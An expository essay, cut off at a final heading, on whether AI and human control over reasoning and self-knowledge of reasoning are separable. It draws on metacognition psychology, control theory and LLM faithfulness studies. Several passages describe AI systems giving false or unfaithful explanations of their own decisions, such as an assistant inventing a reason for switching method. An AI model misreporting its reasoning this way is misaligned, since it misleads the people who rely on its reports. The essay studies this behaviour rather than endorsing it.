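# Executive control and self-knowledge of reasoning as separate capabilities in AI systems

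## What do control over reasoning and knowledge of one's own reasoning mean?

Executive control is the capacity to direct one's own processing toward a goal, which includes holding the goal, suppressing a response, switching strategy, stopping, and checking a result. Self-knowledge is an accurate representation of one's own states, reasoning or competence that one can report and draw inferences from. Psychologists study both as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People tend to expect the two together because someone who changes course at the right moment can usually give a reason. Whether they do occur together has become a practical question with large language models, which switch methods partway through a problem, decline questions, and write fluent explanations of why they did so that may or may not be true.

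Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant to total ninety invoices ahead of an audit. The assistant adds the first twelve one by one, then writes a short program to do the sum and returns the correct total. It switched at a good moment, since long sums done by hand are prone to error. When asked why it switched, the assistant says it had spotted a mistake in its running total, but there was no mistake. The bookkeeper then sends the request several more times, with and without the word "audit", and the assistant writes the program only when the word is there. Something about the word, rather than a mistake, caused the switch.

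Researchers also use the bookkeeper's check to test explanations, changing one thing and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model reads about Jordan, a colleague who stays late, and judges the act generous. When the word "secretly" is added, the model instead judges that Jordan is taking credit. Since that word is the only controlled difference, the change in verdict is attributed to it, and an explanation that still describes a generous colleague does not reflect what drove the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports real cases. One model's stated reason for its choice in a traffic dilemma did not hold when the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. The paper's main finding,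 however, is that models' explanations generally do help an observer predict what the models will do.

### Two levels, two directions

Analyses of such cases usually start with a model of human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as recalling a word or adding invoices. The meta-level holds a model of the object level that tracks how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, which keeps that model current. Control is the flow from the meta-level to the object level, which starts, continues, changes or stops the object level's work. The paper compares monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

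Their running example is a college student preparing for an exam. She first decides how well she needs to know each item, allowing for what she will forget before the test. After studying an item, she judges how well she knows it. If she judges that she doesn't yet meet her standard, she spends more time on the item or switches to another method she knows, then judges again. Once she judges that she meets the standard, she moves on. Judging how well she knows an item is monitoring, and spending more time, switching methods and moving on are control.

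A student stops studying when she judges that she has mastered the material, and that judgement can be badly wrong. Nelson and Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and the students later recalled 49% of the items. Their control over studying worked as it should, but it relied on inaccurate judgements. Nelson and Narens make the general point that a system can use a distorted picture of itself to change its own behaviour, so the distortions are worth studying along with the accuracy.

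Nelson and Narens hold that control needs a separate monitoring component, "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of it, because acting on a process doesn't in itself provide information about that process. They also describe mechanisms that have only one of the two. One sends commands but gets no feedback, and another, which they call "spylike", has full information but no influence. Their framework therefore allows control and monitoring to exist separately in principle. It also links them, because the meta-level contains a model of the object level. Nelson and Narens cite a 1970 demonstration by Conant and Ashby that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process toward a goal. How good the model must be and whether the system must be able to talk about it are separate questions.

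### Four things under one word

Nelson and Narens measured monitoring mainly by asking people, treating introspection as an imperfect instrument whose distortions need charting. Still, a single answer then has to represent the information a person has, her knowledge of it, and what she says about it. These distinctions are even more blurred in AI research. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no clear definition of metacognition. One group they cite uses the term for a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations. Another uses it for the model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A third uses it for keeping up performance by changing strategy when the task changes. Two papers can therefore both report "metacognition" without measuring any of the same things. Shakarian (2026),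 in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, also finds plenty of work on detecting errors but very little on control.

It helps to keep four things apart: control, monitoring signals, self-knowledge and self-report.

Control does not always involve information about oneself. In the Stroop test, people see the word "RED" in blue ink and have to name the ink color, which means suppressing the habit of reading the word. Holding the goal "name the ink color" might be enough to do this. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) accordingly counts control as metacognitive only when it uses a representation of some property of one's own processing.

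A monitoring signal is any internal quantity that tracks how processing is going, whether or not the system can report it. Shea and colleagues give the example of a population of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the population shows how closely the neurons agree, and hence how reliable the estimate is. The brain uses that information if some later process gives the estimate less weight when the spread is large, but it need not, and a scientist with electrodes might be the only one who does. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) want to reserve the word "metacognitive" for monitoring that is available for evaluation or control. That is a reasonable rule for the word, but researchers still need the broader term "monitoring signal" because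 they can find such a signal inside a system before they know whether it has any effect.

Self-knowledge requires a representation that is accurate and available to the processes that reason and speak. A signal can affect behavior without meeting this requirement. Shea and colleagues note that people slow down after errors they do not know they have made. Some process in them registers the error and adjusts their pace, but they cannot report it. Shea and colleagues suggest that humans have explicit self-knowledge mainly for working with each other. A person's learning processes can use that person's own uncertainty without words, but they have no direct access to anyone else's, so two people who share a task do better if they can tell each other how sure they are. If this is right, controlling one's own thought was never the main function of explicit self-knowledge.

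Self-report is what a system says about itself. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect the process behind a decision, from plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable. It also separates accounts of reasoning steps from reports of states, such as "I'm uncertain". Either kind of report can be true by luck. If an assistant adds "I may be wrong about this" to every answer, the warning will be correct whenever the assistant errs, but it won't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

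### What they look like in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each run, called a forward pass, sends the text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. These new numbers are called activations, and they depend on the text. The weights, which determine how each layer computes, are set by training and in ordinary use stay the same between conversations.

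AI assistants are trained in two broad stages. First, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in the style in which it began. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards for good ones to turn the base model into an assistant that answers, declines and calls itself "I". Both stages shape how the assistant talks about itself, because the original text is full of people describing their own minds and post-training rewards some ways of talking over others. Either stage could lead the assistant to talk convincingly about inner states even if it has no self-knowledge.

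Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model generates before its answer and uses as input while it continues. The invoice assistant's change of method would be visible there. But the chain of thought shows only part of the computation, because the activations determine the probabilities for each next token and the text records only the token that was produced.

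In these terms, control shows up as a change in what the model does next, a monitoring signal is a pattern in the activations, and a self-report is more tokens. Because a self-report is more tokens, the model explains its answer in a further computation, with the answer already in front of it. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains, nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever caused the answer. The model may make up a likely story from the answer alone, as an outside observer could. Later passes can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, so an explanation can reflect the real cause, but that doesn't prove that it does. When an explanation leaves out a factor known to have changed the answer, the explaining computation may never have engaged that factor or may have used it without naming it, and the transcript looks the same in both cases.

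### Good and poor, in four combinations

Control and self-knowledge both come in degrees, and a system may do well at either in arithmetic and badly in medicine. If we simplify by treating each as present or absent, a system can have both, only control, only self-knowledge, or neither.

| | Good self-knowledge | Poor self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Good control** | An assistant declines to state a dose for a drug that it cannot identify, gives that as its reason, and answers once the user supplies the leaflet. | The invoice assistant switches method at the right moment and gives a false reason. |
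| **Poor control** | A model keeps writing a number that it recognises as wrong. | Students stop studying too early, sure that they know the material. |

*Answer Thrashing*, a web page that collects examples from the system card (the developer's published report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a real case of a model that kept writing a wrong number. The model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" when its reasoning put the answer at 405 or 810, and it complained about the error in the same text. Anthropic, the developer, also includes a section on "answer thrashing" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's self-knowledge in this case is narrow. It noticed that the number it wrote differed from the one it had worked out, which any reader of the transcript could also see, but nothing in the episode suggests that it could tell why it kept writing the wrong number.

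A model's fluent description of its own bias is weak evidence that it knows how it reasoned. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess an author's age and explain their errors. The model whose explanations mentioned stereotyping most was also the most influenced by that bias. The paper interprets those explanations as plausible text, and on that interpretation the model has poor self-knowledge as well as poor control.

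Behaviour can be just as hard to classify. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asks models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. A model that keeps nearly every answer, right or wrong, fits what he calls monitoring without control, but it fits a lack of monitoring equally well. Distinguishing the two would require looking inside the model for a signal of monitoring.

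### Five meanings of "independent"

Whether control and self-knowledge are one capability or two depends on what counts as a difference between capabilities. The weakest claim is that they are different concepts. This seems easy to show but settles little, because different concepts can apply to exactly the same things. In plane geometry, for example, "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" are different concepts, but every triangle that fits one also fits the other. Even the conceptual difference is disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a disagreement between monists, who hold that uncertainty counts as metacognitive only when the creature *judges* itself uncertain, and dualists, who think a feeling of uncertainty can be enough. On the monist view, metacognitive control includes some self-knowledge by definition.

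A double dissociation is a pair of findings: one factor changes capability A and leaves B alone, and another changes B and leaves A alone. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, gives a clean case from a reaction-time experiment. The position of a character on the screen told people which hand to use, and its type, letter or digit, told them whether to respond at all. An awkward pairing of positions with hands slowed the choice of hand by 121 milliseconds and the decision to respond by about 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart slowed the decision by 43 and the choice of hand by 2.5. Those are two parts of one task. Comparing two different tasks is riskier, Sternberg argues, because it takes a theory of what each task involves. That caution applies here, since a test of self-report calls for putting things into words and a test of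 control may not. (A missing effect may also just mean too little data.)

Independence can also mean that the two capabilities are uncorrelated across systems, so knowing how well a model controls its reasoning would not help you predict how well it describes that reasoning. The correlation depends heavily on which systems one compares. If larger models are better at everything, even unrelated capabilities will be correlated across models of different sizes. A small sample can also hide a real link, as Cacioli acknowledges about the weak correlation he found across 20 models.

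Whether control and self-report have separate mechanisms depends on which internal components produce them. Sternberg warns against confusing processes, which belong on a flow chart, with processors, which belong on a circuit diagram, because two distinct processes can run on the same hardware. In a language model, the two capabilities could also share part of a mechanism. For example, both might use the same uncertainty signal from the middle layers but rely on different components after that.

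For developers, the most pressing question is probably whether they can train the two capabilities separately, improving either without changing the other. The answer may depend on the training method as much as on the model. Even separate mechanisms will improve together if the training rewards both, and if one method fails to separate the capabilities, another might still succeed.

Two things can be separate in some of these five senses but not in others. A car's brakes and the lamp that warns of low brake fluid are plainly different things, and either can keep working when the bulb blows or the pads wear out, respectively. Across a thousand old cars, though, their condition will probably correlate, since owners who neglect one tend to neglect the other. Their mechanisms also overlap because both depend on the same reservoir of fluid, but a mechanic can replace the bulb without touching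 the pads. Someone who had seen only the correlation, or only the shared reservoir, might well conclude that the brakes and lamp were a single system.

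## Can a system steer itself well with a poor model of itself?

To correct its own errors, a system needs a signal that tracks how far off it is and a way to see what each correction did. It is less obvious whether the system also needs an accurate model of itself. A short calculation shows how wrong that model can be before the system steers itself less well.

### A wrong estimate that works

Suppose an editor has to trim an article that is 100 words over its limit. She thinks each cut removes two words, but it removes only one. She makes fifty cuts, recounts, and finds the article still 50 words over. Twenty-five more cuts bring it to 25 over. After a few more rounds the article fits, but if asked, she would still say each cut removes two words.

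In general terms, let e be the error, g the true effect of one unit of effort (engineers call this the gain), and b the effect that the controller assumes. To remove an error of e, the controller spends e/b units of effort. Each unit really removes g, so the effort removes eg/b in total, and the error in the next round is

e(1 − g/b)

The editor's g is 1 and her b is 2, so every round halves the error. The table shows what happens with other estimates. A negative number means the article is too short and she has to put words back.

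| Assumed effect of one edit (b) | Each round multiplies the error by | Error, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 100, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 100, 90, 81, 72.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 100, −25, 6.25, −1.6 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 100, −100, 100, −100 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 100, −150, 225, −337.5 |

The error shrinks whenever b is more than half of g. The editor can therefore overrate the effect of her cuts by any amount and still reduce the error, though more slowly. At b = 100, she would need 69 rounds to halve it. Underrating the effect by more than half makes the error grow. If she thinks it takes five edits to change the length by two words (b = 0.4), she makes 250 cuts and leaves the article 150 words short, then adds 375 words and ends up 225 over. Getting the direction wrong also makes the error grow. When a driver reverses a trailer, turning the wheel left sends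 the trailer right, so steering as if there were no trailer makes things worse with every correction.

All of this depends on the recount. If the editor has to file the article after one round without recounting, b = 2 leaves an error of 50 that she doesn't know about.

A sensible editor would notice that fifty cuts had removed fifty words and would change her estimate. She could then trim the next article in a single round. Feedback makes it easy for her to improve her model of herself, but she can manage without a better one while she has that feedback. The improvement helps later, on jobs without feedback.

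Errors in the signal matter more. Suppose her word counter skips 20 words of captions. She cuts until the counter shows the limit, which leaves the article 20 words over. This happens whether b is 2 or 1, so perfect knowledge of her own cuts would not help. The students who stopped studying too early were also relying on a faulty signal.

So a poor self-model does little harm when the signal is good, the system can try again with little effort, and its estimate has the right sign and isn't far too low. An assistant that writes code, runs the tests and reads the error messages can badly misjudge its own skill and still produce working code. The same misjudgement matters much more if the assistant has only one chance to decide whether to delete a database. It also matters when somebody else plans around the estimate. If the editor underestimates the work and tells the layout desk she needs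 only fifty cuts, the page will be late even if she trims the article well.

Some regulators act before there is any error to correct. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, give the example of a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But in a stream of ice-cold air, nerves in the skin register the cold, and the cow starts warming itself before its blood temperature drops. Conant and Ashby rate this kind of regulation above simple error correction, which always leaves some error. However, the cow has to get the size of its response about right without waiting for the result, which in the editor's terms requires a good b. The cow has a good b, presumably because evolution tuned its reflexes, but knows nothing about it. So even where a wrong gain would do harm, the right one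 can be built into the control rule without the system being able to describe it.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," appears to contradict all this directly. It seems to imply that a system that regulates its own reasoning must be a model of that reasoning. Nelson and Narens cited the paper to make roughly this point.

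Conant and Ashby prove something narrower. In their setup, a regulator and the system it regulates jointly produce an outcome, as a heater and the weather jointly produce the temperature of a house. They call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of spread that is zero if the outcome is always the same. A heater that kept the house at a constant five degrees would score perfectly, even though the house would be uncomfortably cold. The theorem is about the simplest regulator among those that achieve the lowest possible entropy.

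The proof considers one state of the regulated system at a time, such as a freezing night. Suppose the heater responds to freezing nights in two different ways, which lead to different indoor temperatures. Favouring the response that leads to the more common temperature would make the outcomes less spread out, so the heater was not optimal. Therefore, in an optimal regulator, every response to a given state leads to the same outcome. An engineer could remove all but one of these responses without making the regulator perform worse, leaving each state paired with exactly one response.

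This pairing is the "model", which for the heater is a list that matches each outdoor temperature to a setting. The list contains nothing about walls, insulation or how heat moves, and if one setting were best in all weather, every entry would be the same. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of their paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He thinks the claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's variables and structure from information about it.

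The theorem therefore does not show that control requires self-knowledge. It covers only optimal regulators, so it doesn't apply to an editor who needs several rounds to reach a good result. Nor does the model have to be explicit. Conant and Ashby say that it may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", as might happen when a neural network is trained. Their corollary about the brain concerns the brain's model of its environment, not of itself. The proof also doesn't show that a regulator can report the pairing it embodies.

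In reasoning, the regulated system is part of the regulator. A defender could argue that this makes reasoning a special case, which is a better objection, but the result is still only a pairing of states with responses. For example, an assistant that writes a program whenever it has more than twelve numbers to add is matching a state of its own work to a response. That makes it a model of its own arithmetic in Conant and Ashby's sense. The rule may work very well, but it doesn't contain the fact that long sums done without a program tend to go wrong. A programmer could have installed the same rule just to save time.

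Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that does cover every good regulator, using a different definition of a model. They treat an agent and its environment as two linked machines and mark some of their joint states as acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if the pair, once inside some set of acceptable joint states, never leaves it. An observer can then interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur with x in that set. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new sensor readings, much as the beliefs of a reasonable but possibly forgetful person would.

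Covering every regulator means that some of the models are trivial. A doorstop counts as a regulator, but it has only one state, so an observer can credit it with only one unchanging belief, that things are as they should be. Virgo and colleagues give a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, as an example at the other extreme. They also stress that the observer chooses the agent's boundary and goal, so the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The model is of the *environment* even when the agent is regulating itself, as an animal does when it keeps its body temperature steady. An observer could redraw the boundary and treat a system's lower-level reasoning as the "environment" of a higher-level controller. That would give a model of reasoning, but it might be no richer than the doorstop's.

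A good regulator still needs information about which state it is in when different states call for different responses. The editor got this information from her word count.

### Different jobs for control and self-description

Several theories of the mind distinguish control from self-description, though they don't all draw the line in the same place. In *What Is Consciousness, and Could Machines Have It?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) distinguish two kinds of processing that the word "consciousness" covers. *Global availability*, or C1, means that the brain has selected a piece of information and shared it widely, so the person can recall it, act on it and talk about it. *Self-monitoring*, or C2, means that the brain obtains information about its own processing, such as how likely a decision is to be right. Dehaene and colleagues illustrate both with a car whose low-fuel light has come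 on. In an ordinary car, the light affects nothing else, and the car passes petrol stations even if they are on its GPS map. With C1, the fuel reading would reach the car's other modules, which could deal with the problem together. With C2, the car would also keep a running record of what its parts can do and how often they fail.

Dehaene and colleagues call C1 (the global availability of information) and C2 (self-monitoring) orthogonal, although both depend on the prefrontal cortex in humans. C1 occurs without C2 when a memory comes to mind without an accurate sense of how reliable it is. Typists who slow down after errors they didn't notice show C2 without C1.

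Self-knowledge requires both C1 and C2, since the information has to be about oneself and also available for reasoning and speech. The typists have a monitoring signal that they cannot report, which counts as C2 but not as self-knowledge. Simple control apparently requires neither. Dehaene and colleagues cite experiments in which cues that people never consciously saw affected which task they prepared for, or whether they held back a movement, though such unconscious effects tend to be small and short-lived. They think C1 is necessary for control that has to bridge a delay or resist a short-term impulse. But the information that has to be widely available for this may be entirely about the task. Their example is an elephant walking many kilometres to a water hole. It has to keep its destination in mind, but it could do so without assessing its own memory.

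Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude Possess a Conscious Global Workspace?*, claim that a system can route information flexibly only if it maintains a model of its own capacity. This is hard to reconcile with calling C1 and C2 orthogonal, or with their view, in the same commentary, that a language model seems to have C1 before post-training but not C2. The weaker claim that such a model *improves* routing is easier to defend. A good example from the 2017 paper is that children doing mental arithmetic can judge how well they count, add or recall answers, and use those judgements to choose a method.

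Shea and colleagues see explicit self-knowledge as mainly for cooperation, and they separate it from internal control by who uses the information. This is plausible partly because an internal signal can be in any format, as long as the process that receives it responds properly, whereas two people combining their judgements must convert their private signals into something both can weigh, such as "fairly sure". Dehaene and colleagues cite an experiment in which two people who shared their confidence made better decisions together than either did alone. The account also fits the editor, whose false belief led to only a few extra rounds until the layout desk relied on it. The separation is probably incomplete, though, since someone who has told a colleague "I always get this step wrong" may well check the step more carefully afterwards.

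The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory is harder to reconcile with a clean separation between control and self-knowledge, because it makes control depend on a self-model. Attention is the process by which the brain gives some signals priority over others. Graziano proposes that the brain controls attention with the help of a simplified model of it, much as it uses a model of the body to control the limbs. The model leaves out neurons and the competition between signals because control doesn't require those details. People who rely on this model to describe their attention therefore describe something like a mental grip on things, with no mechanism behind it.

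Conant and Ashby include subway maps among their examples of models, and note that only the points of connection in them are valid. A passenger can use such a map to change trains correctly and still be badly wrong about the distance between two stations. If Graziano is right, the self-model is like this, and it is inaccurate partly because a simpler model is handier for control. His theory therefore counts against the idea that a system can control its attention well with no self-model, but it allows the self-model to be a poor description. Dehaene and Naccache, who link this kind of schematic model to their C2, also take seriously the possibility that human consciousness is a fallible inner model.

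The philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes making a decision from finding out why one made it. He argues that people have no direct access to their own judgements and decisions, and learn about them by interpretation, using the same ability with which they work out what other people think. They have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech, mental images and feelings, but they still have to interpret it. The process doesn't *feel* like interpretation, so people take the result for direct knowledge. On this view a decision can be excellent and the explanation of it wrong, because a different process produced the explanation from incomplete evidence. The invoice assistant's explanation would make sense if a similar process produced it. Noticing an error is a common reason to change method, so an interpreter with only the transcript might well suggest it.

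Carruthers and Shea can both be right if they are describing different states. A person might be able to more or less read her confidence from an internal signal, but have to reconstruct her reasons for a choice. Experiments in which people defend choices they never made support Carruthers on reasons, but they don't show that reports of confidence work the same way. The difference matters a lot in practice for AI systems, because a report that reads out an internal signal can give a user information that isn't in the transcript, while a report that interprets the transcript gives only what a careful reader could have worked out.

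### Is self-regulation a kind of introspection?

One way to reconnect control and self-knowledge is to define introspection in terms of control. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish come close to this. They count a system as introspecting when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to guide its behaviour as it goes along. They made the definition broad so that it can apply to animals and machines.

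In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that self-regulation is far too common to count as introspection. The immune system and the processes behind sweating both monitor and regulate the body, and neither introspects. She also imagines a smart heating system with a thermostat in every room. The thermostats exchange readings and adjust to one another, the system sends updates to the owner's phone, and an AI assistant adapts the settings to the owner's sleep. The system monitors, regulates and communicates, but Zakharova thinks that calling any of this introspection would trivialise the word.

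Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a thermostat's states aren't mental states. Zakharova anticipates this and answers that their definition doesn't require a system to represent its mental states *as* mental, so the monitoring mechanism could be the same whether or not the states are mental. She adds that if the thermostats' states happened to correlate closely with a person's mental states, the person could "introspect" by looking at the readouts. This last step is weaker, because Kammerer and Frankish explicitly exclude a scientist who learns about her own mind by applying a theory to brain images, and a person checking thermostat readouts looks very similar. The heating example also has a problem, because a thermostat measures the room's temperature, not how well the system processes its readings.

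Still, Zakharova is right that Kammerer and Frankish don't say clearly which kinds of self-monitoring count as introspection. By her account, they hold that introspection *typically* produces beliefs about one's own mind, as opposed to states that the rest of the system cannot access. Their best reply is probably to make this a requirement. The information would then have to be about the system's own processing and available for inferences outside the control loop it came from. The immune system fails this test, and so does the heating system as she describes it. A heating system that inferred that its bedroom forecasts are wrong on sunny days, warned the owner, and did not guarantee a temperature for the afternoon would be a less clear case.

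The tightened definition no longer treats control as sufficient for introspection, so it is consistent with Zakharova's main point that good self-regulation is not in itself evidence that a system introspects. (Her paper also makes the separate claim that language models cannot introspect because they lack a persisting subject.) Under this definition, evidence of introspection would also have to show that the system can use the information about itself for other purposes. An editor who knew that each of her cuts removes one word could tell the layout desk how long she needs, or decide that rewriting the last paragraph would be quicker. If the same number exists only as a setting in her trimming routine, it helps her only to trim articles.

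## How do control and self-knowledge come apart in people?

People who can catch a ball have a rule that, like the editor's hidden number, works only inside one routine. When a ball flies straight towards a catcher, the angle at which she looks up at it rises and then falls if the ball will drop short, and rises faster and faster if it will go over her head. If the ball will reach her at eye level, the angle keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Catchers run at whatever speed keeps the angle rising this way, so they reach the ball without having to work out where it will land.

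In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) tested whether people know how they catch a ball. In their first experiment, 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games explained how they would decide which way to run. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was a physics student reasoning from first principles. Some of the others credited experience, and the rest said they watched for the top of the ball's flight, which someone facing the ball can't see.

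Next, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked them to imagine how it would change. The students were up to 98% accurate for other flights but only 28% accurate for a ball caught at eye level, and they were about equally confident in all their answers. Finally, nine people paid attention to their gaze while they caught real balls, then chose from seven descriptions of what it had done. On the catch closest to eye level, video showed their gaze rising throughout, but only one of the nine chose the correct description. Six said their gaze had risen and then stayed level, and two said it had dropped sharply at the end.

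Part of the failure came from how the researchers asked the question. Accuracy for eye-level catches was 53% when people could pick a description right after a catch, compared with 28% when they had to imagine the catch and describe it in their own words. But people were often confident in their answers, which suggests they weren't simply unsure. Among the nine catchers, the better players were more confident than the non-players but no more accurate.

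People can also correct their hand movements for distortions they don't notice. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, had people draw lines straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a computer's version of the line, which on some trials veered off by up to ten degrees. People steered their hand the other way to make the line they saw straight. Afterwards, they greatly underestimated how far their hand had strayed from straight ahead.

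Typists are a useful case because an experimenter can change what they see without changing what they do. In 2010 Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists type words on a computer that secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The typists took credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted errors. But their fingers slowed down after the errors they had really made, including those the computer had corrected, and not after the inserted ones.

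*Do you know where your fingers have been? (2010)* tested what skilled typists know about the keyboard. Typists who had to imagine the keyboard made larger errors about the direction from one letter to another than typists who could look at it or type the two letters first. Typing presumably helped because the typists could notice where their fingers went. They could access this knowledge by using it and watching the result, which is roughly how Carruthers thinks people learn about their own decisions.

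### What a single dissociation leaves open

In the line-drawing experiment, the computer's distortion changed people's movements but had little effect on their reports. This single dissociation doesn't require two systems. Suppose the brain has one estimate of how far the hand has strayed, and a person corrects for any deviation above one degree but mentions only those above fifteen. A ten-degree distortion would then change the movement but not the report, even though both depend on the same estimate.

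*Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* reports that people following a moving target could not tell a 20-degree rotation of their movements from no rotation, though it changed how they moved. They did notice a 60-degree rotation. The paper interprets this as evidence for distinct levels of control and awareness, but a single signal could produce the same pattern if awareness had a higher threshold than control.

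The problem is common in psychology because tasks differ in difficulty. If students lose a night's sleep, their marks may drop on a hard arithmetic test and stay the same on an easy one. This wouldn't show that hard and easy sums use separate abilities, because a tired student can still do well on an easy test. Describing a movement may likewise be harder than making it.

A double dissociation answers the objection that reporting is just harder than controlling, at least in its simple form. If that were the only difference, anything that affected reports should affect control too. Logan and Crump found that what typists' fingers had done affected their speed but not their reports, while what the screen showed affected only their reports. Both effects appeared within a single task, which avoids Sternberg's worry about comparing two different tasks.

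But the typists may have had good information about their keystrokes and thought the screen was better evidence, which is sensible when the question is whether a word came out right. The experiment does show that their reports and their finger movements depended on different evidence, but not that they could never have reported the information that guided their fingers.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, separated control from verbal knowledge by training. One of their tasks was to run a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ. The player tries to keep production at 9,000 tons. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P is production in thousands of tons, then

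new P = 2W − previous P

with both numbers kept between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also moves production one step up or down at random. Players don't see the equation, and the factory is confusing without it. Suppose production is 6,000 tons and the player hires 800 workers. Ignoring the random part, production rises to 10,000. If she keeps the same 800 workers, it falls back to 6,000.

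Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at running such systems but not at answering written questions about them, while verbal instruction had the opposite effect. For a long time, psychologists cited this double dissociation as evidence for two kinds of learning, only one of which people can put into words.

The two kinds of knowledge can still work together. People's control improved when they received instruction and also talked aloud as they worked, although talking aloud without instruction had no effect. In a later paper, Berry and Broadbent found that how obvious the link is between a decision and its effect matters a great deal. When the link is easy to see, people are presumably more likely to learn to use it and to describe it at the same time.

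The questions tested players' knowledge of the factory, though, rather than their knowledge of themselves. A player who always hires 900 workers might describe her own strategy perfectly and still have no idea what 500 workers would produce. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) reports a repeat of the experiment with 38 students in Bonn. Five of them were rather like this player and wrote that the important thing was to keep the workforce at about 900. They got no credit for this, because the scored questions were about what the factory would do next. The factory experiments therefore show that people can control something without being able to explain how it works, which is only indirect evidence about whether they can explain how they themselves work.

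### One ability that looks like two

In 1988 John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed that even a double dissociation can come from a single underlying quantity. Suppose that everyone has some level of understanding of the factory, from 0 to 10. Control improves with understanding only up to level 5, where people are already doing as well as the random part allows. The written questions are so hard that nobody gets any right below level 5. Practice that raised beginners' understanding, but not past level 5, would then improve only their control, while a course that raised the understanding of players already above level 5 would improve only their answers.

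| Training | Understanding | Control score | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, for beginners | 2 → 5 | 20 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Course, for advanced players | 5 → 8 | 50 → 50 | 0 → 30 |

Practice improved only control and the course improved only answers, even though understanding was the only thing that changed in either group. This result depends on the two groups starting at different levels. If they start at the same level, the training that adds more understanding should do at least as well on both scores, so the pattern in the table can't occur.

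Even if everyone starts at the same level, another explanation could still rely on a single quantity, how much a person plays by feel. Perhaps the more she does so, the better she controls the factory and the worse she answers questions. Practice would then increase playing by feel, and instruction would reduce it. If both scores had a floor, this too would look like a double dissociation.

To rule out both explanations, Dunn and Kirsner looked for a reversed association, in which the two scores move together in some comparisons and in opposite directions in others. A single quantity can't produce this pattern as long as increasing it never raises a score at one level and lowers the same score at another.

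Berry and Broadbent's results suggest that control and self-knowledge can vary separately. People who practised were better at controlling the task than people who received instruction, but worse at answering questions about it. Instruction combined with talking aloud improved control, and presumably improved the answers too, since instruction alone did. Control and question answering therefore differed in opposite directions in the first comparison and probably improved together in the second. This evidence is not decisive, because it combines results across three experiments and relies on several findings of no effect.

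Even a perfect reversed association would show only that at least two factors are involved, not that they are control and knowledge of one's own reasoning. Buchner and colleagues suggest a simpler difference, that good and bad players *see* different things.

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the systems better tended to answer questions about them worse. One possible explanation is that good players keep the factory's production near the target, so they see the same few situations repeatedly. Bad players let production vary more widely and learn what happens in many more situations, which helps them because the questions cover the factory's whole range. If this is right, the finding can be explained without assuming that one kind of learning interferes with the other.

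In the second half of the Bonn experiment, students who saw more different situations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). But a second experiment, with 81 students, partly went against the theory. Students who got a new target in each round saw about 40 situations, compared with 31 for students who kept the same target, but answered fewer questions correctly. Buchner and colleagues suspect that these students saw too many situations to remember.

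Their general lesson for interpreting dissociations still seems right to me, and it applies well beyond the sugar task. Before concluding that people can't report the knowledge they act on, an experimenter should make sure the questions are about that knowledge. Reed and colleagues took care to ask about the angle that controls how people run.

### Noisy scores hide real correlations

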